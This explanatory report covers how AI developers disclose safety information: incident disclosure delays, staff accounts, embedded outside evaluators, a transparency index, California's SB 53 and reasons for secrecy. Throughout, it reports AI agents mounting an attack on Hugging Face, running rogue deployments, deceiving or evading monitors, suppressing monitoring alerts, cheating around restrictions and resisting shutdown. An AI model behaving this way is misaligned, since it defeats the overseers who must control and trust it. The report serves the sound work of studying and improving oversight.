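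The delay between an incident and its disclosure includes the time the developer takes to discover the incident and the time it then takes to tell others, so a long delay does not necessarily mean that the company kept a known incident secret. OpenAI discovered that it was responsible about a week after the attack, then disclosed this within a day. Anthropic's July review missed the January incident, so the company took at least six months to discover it and then at most six weeks to disclose it. A rule requiring developers to report incidents within a few days of discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring and regular searches of old records.

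Because of the eight-month delay, Anthropic also released the finished Opus 4.6 before anyone at the company had noticed what the early checkpoint had done, so the system card could not include the incident.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that this model, unlike those in Anthropic's own incidents, was supposed to have internet access. Better sandboxing alone would therefore not have prevented the problem. Anthropic identified failures in its security and two faults in its models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

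These cases cannot show how often such incidents happen, because they include only those that someone noticed and disclosed. A developer that searches its records thoroughly may therefore appear less safe than one that never looks. A low number of published incidents is reassuring only if the developer also states how many records it searched and what it looked for.

### Information from employees

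Staff can reveal concerns that a company's official documents leave out. In late November 2026, Axios reported on a dispute inside Anthropic and OpenAI about their unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. The two main concerns relayed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* are that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat and get around their restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their reasoning or give deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

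Some employees thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If developers did that, public benchmarks would reveal much less about how capable the best models were, and few outsiders would be able to test the most dangerous ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. In their replies, the companies did not address the claim that models deceive their monitors.

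Anonymous accounts are difficult to check. Two dozen sources show that the concerns extend beyond one unhappy employee, but not how many colleagues agree. People who are worried may also be more willing to speak to a reporter. OpenAI's findings about Astra's ability to evade monitors support part of what the sources said. But Astra did so mostly when testers told it to, whereas the employees' accounts suggest that newer models may deceive monitors without such instructions. Transcripts of the newer models' tests, including the instructions given, would help outsiders judge whether this is true. METR has called for much stronger whistleblower protection, which would make it safer for employees to provide such evidence.

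## Outside evaluators with access to internal information

Employees can tell the public things their company would rather leave out, but the public usually cannot check the employees' account or the company's. The evidence is in transcripts, training records and internal messages, which developers have some good reasons not to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some of the material could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computation, is commercially sensitive.

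An outside evaluator can get around this problem by reading the confidential evidence and publishing only a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend), argues that outside evaluators can also contribute expertise. Developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but they don't need specialists in scheming to build a good product. An evaluator that works with several developers can bring those specialists together, though only if outside assessment becomes normal practice.

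Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. This is an improvement only if the evaluator saw the relevant evidence and was free to publish unfavorable findings.

### Levels of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public product or weights | Test the released model | Earlier versions and all internal evidence |
| Pre-release model | Find problems before the launch | How the developer trained and used the model |
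| Reasoning and internal documents | Look for signs of cheating, and compare a developer's claims with its evidence | Whatever the developer did not hand over |
| Employee-like access | Search internal systems, question staff and follow decisions | Excluded categories, and anything nobody recorded |

METR has evaluated models at every level of access. It tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account METR published.

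Testing only a model's answers can show what it does but seldom why. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) therefore argues for white-box methods, which examine the computations inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) argued that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes deeper access more urgent. Records of a model's ordinary use inside the developer help address this problem, since the model did not produce them for an evaluator.

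Evaluators also need time. Some have had less than a week before a release, while others have had more than 20 working days, long enough to design tests for a particular model and repeat any that go wrong.

Deeper access creates risks for both evaluators and developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets to protect. If a developer sees their private test questions, it could train its next model on them. Developers worry about leaks, with some reason. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

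### METR's review of a risk report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is the clearest example of what internal documents add. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this argument mainly on the survey of 16 staff that it had also used for the Opus 4.6 system card.

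METR saw the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. It also used material from an earlier review, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same answer as staff who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting staff enter any percentage.

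Five of the 16 participants had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also thought that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic provided.

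METR also found a gap in the main argument. Anthropic had considered whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, but AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. For example, models might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. By the speed-up formula given earlier, an AI that instantly did 90% of the work would make research ten times as fast.

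METR assessed five of Anthropic's claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of them, including the overall conclusion. It still agreed with four of the claims and was uncertain about the remaining one, which was that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not Anthropic's case for it. It relied substantially on its own evaluations and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic did not have those months of use as evidence when it released the model, so the review better supports the claim that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect than the claim that Anthropic had shown this before launch.

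METR wrote two versions of the review, one covering Anthropic's report as METR received it and one assuming that Anthropic will make two corrections. Anthropic would state that one respondent never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections make the report more accurate but don't fix the survey's main weaknesses. METR (2026) had used the same format in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

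Anthropic could have redacted the May review or, because the process was still a pilot, vetoed it, but it did neither. A veto matters even if companies seldom use it, because readers cannot tell how many reviews are missing. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews, 30 are unfavourable and companies block half of those. Readers then see 15 unfavourable reviews out of 85, or 18% instead of 30%. Anthropic had partly guarded against this by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published.

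### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went beyond checking a developer's own argument. This pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined each company's practices as well as its models. METR intended to repeat the assessment periodically, regardless of model release dates. This schedule suits internal deployment because some internal models are never released.

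Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust against efforts to find and stop it, but METR expected such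 deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The attack on Hugging Face happened four months after the assessment period ended. It is consistent with METR's conclusion that internal agents might act without permission, but it does not test the claim about robustness.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw without announcement before it had approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether any company besides the four participants did so. METR also explicitly mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

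METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies subtly influenced the report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful as evidence about the industry than for deciding which of the four companies manages its agents best.

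### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said it expected them to watch models develop during training, follow important decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for their access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them.

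Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval.

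The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the outside evaluators as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the evaluators' work separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

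OpenAI announced its first phase on 16 November. Its four partners have narrower assignments, described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and carry out a separate assessment of monitoring.
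- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal computations of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety.

The agreements with METR at Anthropic and with Apollo at OpenAI are similar in size but differ in scope and publication rules.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
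| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert oversight |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessment staff | Selected models, checkpoints, data, records and researchers |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Restrictions on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds |
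| Possible redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, and it can publicly question them | Yes, and it can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo will test the claims that training did not reward subversion, that it does not appear in demanding tests, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders cannot check the claim about internal use without company records. OpenAI can restrict access to some relevant information, so Apollo's conclusions will depend partly on what it is allowed to see.

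*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules for publication. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo must also describe its limitations, including any questions it could not assess.

If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or secondhand claims, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its own conduct. That control will be greatest over events that no document records, such as a decision managers made in a meeting.

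Redactions do much less harm when evaluators are allowed to discuss them. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed the omitted material: details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the omissions had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to take his word for that, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing.

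### Who chooses the questions and who pays

OpenAI chose the subject of each assessment. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but the first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Starting there is sensible because the research prototype's training contributed to the Hugging Face attack. However, METR could miss a worse problem in another run.

Anthropic's least restrictive terms also apply only to METR. Reuters reports that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier have narrow assignments and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the third also get employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, has only first-tier access for its review of the August Risk Report's conclusions about chemical and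 biological weapons.

Anthropic still controls whether SecureBio publishes an independent judgement. Such a judgement is especially valuable in biology because outsiders can repeat few of the important tests, though caution about publishing is understandable because one detail could help an attacker. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

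Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, an evaluator cannot own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

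Accenture is large enough that losing Anthropic as a customer might not threaten it, and its experience of how businesses use AI could help it find problems that researchers would miss. It still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so its findings will deserve more confidence if it can publish them freely and another evaluator can check them.

Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers, and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment resembles contract work for OpenAI. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, an article about the deal on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic had invested $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire chose to remain independent, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it may make OpenAI's models safer without telling the public much about how safe they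 are.

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to and free use of their models. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million from funders. This funding arrangement removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company can still decline to work with METR again. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided because evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Developers also choose their evaluators, so they could replace an evaluator known for harsh findings with a more accommodating one.

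### Small teams, narrower terms and frightened staff

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas six people at an AI company would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He welcomes the arrangement but wants people to treat its findings as those of a pilot.

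Anthropic searched 481 million test records after its incidents. If evaluators read 3,000 of them at random and found no problems, about 0.1% of all the records, or 481,000, could still have one, at 95% confidence. A small team therefore cannot rule out rare incidents by reading random samples. It can do much better by choosing suspicious cases, checking the tools that search the rest and asking staff where to look. It is also well placed to check specific claims, as METR did with the survey of 16 people.

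The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, because the developer's staff know its systems best. That is a fair limit on what to expect from six people, but it doesn't justify keeping the team at six as the company builds more capable models.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's first phase is that Altman had promised employee-level access, while the agreements provide "some of the same internal resources" that researchers use. OpenAI presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, a weaker voluntary agreement, and its announcement does not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz still praises the choice of partners and hopes the programme will lead to the fuller access. OpenAI has said that longer embedded engagements will follow. It has not yet met the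 pledge, but a four-month pilot is too little evidence to conclude that OpenAI has abandoned it.

Access to staff is useful only if they feel able to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to such groups. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the fear could make interviews less informative even if OpenAI's decision was justified. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. These would reduce the problem, but employees would also need to know what they were allowed to discuss.

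### The first publications

METR's terms have improved quickly. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. By mid-October, Anthropic had given up its veto over the embedded team's reports.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. The first came five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so METR had probably done most of the work under earlier arrangements. In both cases, METR was reviewing an argument Anthropic had written. An investigation the embedded team chose itself would be a better test of what employee-like access adds.

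Outside assessments can also lag behind releases. The review on automated research appeared at least nine weeks after the report it assessed, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by starting work before the developer finishes its report. But Apollo's four months at OpenAI will end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest, and by then OpenAI may have replaced some of the models Apollo examines.

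## How much developers disclose, what the law requires and why they withhold

Embedded evaluators work inside only a few companies, so outsiders depend on what other developers choose to publish. The broadest measure of this disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers began in 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks, so the index includes companies such as IBM as well as the frontier developers.

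### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025. The researchers drew up 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information a company could disclose, with notes on what counts as a satisfactory answer. They gathered information about each company's flagship model and practices, and gave the company a point for every indicator it satisfied. They also let companies clarify their practices and disclose more.

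Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computation. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern how people use it after release.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New 100 |
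| Source of information | Researchers' search of public material | Companies' own reports | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |

The 2024 and 2025 means are not strictly comparable. In 2024, the researchers asked companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Without that new information, the 2024 mean would have been about 41, almost the same as in 2025. For 2025, the researchers also changed the indicators, set a higher standard for several of them and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored poorly.

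Much of the rise and fall may therefore reflect how willing companies were to answer the researchers. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

Comparing only the nine companies scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers. Seven of them lost points, including OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37), while IBM and Writer gained. Mistral did not write its own report in 2025, which probably lowered its score, but Anthropic did not write one either and lost only five points. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. This is the clearest evidence of a real decline because it does not depend on the scoring.

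IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. xAI's score may be out of date, since the company published much more about Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

A company's total score is weak evidence of how much it discloses about catastrophic risk. On a generous count, about 20 of the 100 indicators are relevant: five on risk evaluations, five on safeguards and model theft, one on risk thresholds, and about nine on matters such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Another 12 cover data acquisition. A company could score 80 while disclosing nothing on the 20 relevant indicators, or score 20 by disclosing only what they cover. None of the 100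 covers how a developer's staff use unreleased models.

IBM shows that a company can disclose far more than the frontier developers do. But its models are not at the frontier, so it has less to reveal about dangerous capabilities and fewer secrets that rivals want.

The index is more useful for finding particular gaps. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, which readers need to know to judge contamination. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Most developers published capability and risk evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

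### California's disclosure law

A company that ignores the index risks only a low score. California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. It covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* and other legal summaries describe these duties. A large developer must:

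- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from internal use;
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and whether outside evaluators took part;
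- send catastrophic risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. A system card can serve as the published report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

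SB 53 requires developers to publish the report on a covered model no later than they release the model. This addresses the kind of delay that occurred with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people used for weeks before Google published a model card. But outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is covered, because most developers do not disclose how much computation they used for training.

A legal duty to follow a published framework gives outsiders more assurance than a voluntary promise, but how binding a commitment is depends on which document contains it. Anthropic lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* states only that it "may serve some regulatory requirements", so a reader cannot assume that every commitment in it is legally binding.

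California keeps incident reports mostly private. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) says the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) adds that the reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them.

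The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was reported hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on whether the agents' deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Many warning signs that would interest outsiders, such as the agents' first message board, may fall outside the definition.

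### Other laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The table compares the main duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers | General-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations |
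| Public information | Safety framework and a report with each model | Safety framework | Summary of training data |
| Information for officials | Risk assessments and critical incidents | Incidents, within 72 hours | Technical documentation, risk assessments and serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

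The European rules cover smaller models than California's, but they give the public less information about catastrophic risk because most of it goes to regulators. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

The penalties differ enormously for a large company. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of its third-quarter revenue, while three per cent of its nine-month revenue is about $1 billion. The Californian fine alone is a weak deterrent, though a developer might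 still obey the law to avoid bad publicity or an investigation.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no penalty, and nobody can enforce it in court. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check more than SB 53 requires, since that law makes developers say whether outsiders took part in an assessment but does not require them to use outsiders.

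Congress may limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, covers developers of models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's original text would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of the bill's sponsors released an outline that would instead preserve state laws that are more protective.

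The industry argues for a single national standard because conflicting state rules raise costs, particularly for small companies. That argument is weaker for a law like SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But some opposition goes beyond these costs. The White House called Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act "an unfixable bill" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill used thresholds similar to SB 53's and would also have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days.

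### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or deceptive business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and other reports. These claims rest on laws that apply to any business, so the case may establish more about when safety assurances are misleading than about what SB 53 requires developers to publish.

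The California attorney general's office, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and notified the organisations affected, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified.

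No court has ruled on the allegations. But if the account of the subpoenas is accurate, even a state with legal powers can struggle to get information that a developer wants to keep private. Researchers who send a voluntary questionnaire have much less leverage.

### Trade secrets

Developers have a legitimate reason to protect expensive research. A rival that knows a model's architecture, data mixture and training method can avoid many failed experiments. Even the amount of computation used can reveal a company's strategy. Anthropic therefore redacts details about its training methods and the organisations it works with from its risk reports.

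The index is partial evidence that commercial success does not always require secrecy. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM and AI21 Labs, disclose far more about how they build their models than companies with consumer products do, and business customers may even reward openness. This evidence is less persuasive for training methods at the frontier, where a discovery can be worth billions of dollars.

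Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to withhold safety results. A rival learns little about how to train a model from hearing that it failed a sabotage test or how many times testers tried to break its safeguards. If a figure is relevant but sensitive, a developer could publish a range or wait several months to release it. For example, it could disclose that a training run used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations without revealing how it allocated them.

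### Information useful to attackers

Some details would directly help people do harm. A full account of how GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser could serve as instructions for criminals, and a description of which biology questions a model answers well could show someone which ones are most useful to ask.

This reason is often temporary. Security researchers commonly give a software maker time to fix a flaw and then publish the details. OpenAI could likewise name the browser and operating system once their makers have fixed the flaws. Dangerous biological knowledge may never become safe to publish, so in that field readers can ask only for the type of test, the criteria and the result.

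Attackers would gain almost nothing from knowing how much remaining risk a company would accept, and publishing that limit before the tests would make it harder to change afterwards.

### Test questions in training data

Published test questions can contaminate the training data of later models, including the developer's own, so developers have a good reason to keep current questions private. But a company that does so can score lower on the index, because several indicators measure whether it discloses the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat an evaluation.

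A developer that keeps its test questions secret can still publish a few examples, the number of questions, the grading rules and the settings, and it can release the full set when it retires the test. It can also give the questions to an independent evaluator to run the test. To help show that it didn't replace the questions after seeing the results, it can publish a cryptographic hash in advance. This is a short code computed from the test file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code.

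### Candour and punishment

A developer that reports its own failures gives critics, rivals and prosecutors evidence against it. For example, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that their company should publish less or avoid such research.

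According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which relays reporting by Politico, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring a different kind of punishment, through investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government procurement. The warning concerns political advocacy more than test results, but executives may not expect officials to distinguish between the two.

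Withholding information also has disadvantages for developers. Hugging Face revealed the July attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, so saying nothing would not have kept the incident secret for long. California also accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency", and the company would have a stronger defence if it had answered the state's questions fully.

Regulators could do more to reward early reports. American aviation authorities generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, and an AI regulator could similarly reduce penalties for developers. It should not do so for a company that knowingly takes a dangerous risk and then reports the result, because companies could then avoid punishment for deliberate risks by disclosing them.

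### Securities law and Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion from public investors. American rules restrict what a company may say before a share offering, and investors in a listed company can sue over misleading statements. An internal measure such as log-perplexity could move the share price because it gives some indication of how strong the next model will be. Lawyers may therefore prefer general warnings to exact figures, which could later prove wrong.

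Securities law mainly restricts misleading or selective statements. A company can usually avoid selective disclosure by publishing a figure to everyone at once. The rules also allow it to share information with people who agree to keep it confidential, who can include outside evaluators.

The same law also compels disclosure. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including models that resist being shut down, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate and safeguard its new models.

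The length of a disclosure is a poor measure of its candour. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down the danger. Risk factors also tend to describe what *could* happen, which protects a company from lawsuits but doesn't tell readers how likely each outcome is. A risk report that calls an outcome "very unlikely" is vague, but it at least commits the developer to a judgement.

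Investors and the public also need to know different things. The State of AI, an industry site, points out that the rules on risk factors assume the worst outcome is a financial loss. An investor may accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large profit, but people who own no shares would bear much of the harm.

The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that shareholders could become a strong constituency for transparent safety practices and that lawmakers could adapt the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That 2002 law requires managers to assess their internal financial controls and many public companies to have an auditor verify the assessment. A version for AI could require independent audits of important safety controls, such as sandboxes and monitoring.

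Such an audit would test whether a control works, which is more informative than a longer list of risks. But AI evaluators are still developing the kind of detailed standards that financial auditors apply. Public investors are also unlikely to force Anthropic to disclose more, because its founders hold 50.1% of the vote.

### Tiered disclosure

Most of these reasons are objections to public disclosure and have much less force when the recipient is a regulator or a vetted evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose tiered disclosure about internal use, with public summaries and confidential details. A developer could apply the same division more widely, roughly as follows.

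| Subject | For the public | For regulators and vetted evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Result, criteria, number of tasks and elicitation effort | Questions, transcripts and unrepaired flaws |
| Training | Approximate computation and main stages | Exact computation, architecture and methods |
| Internal use | Date of first use, types of work and main safeguards | Logs, access rules and weaknesses in monitoring |
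| Incidents | Date, harm, cause and time of discovery | Full records and identities of those affected |

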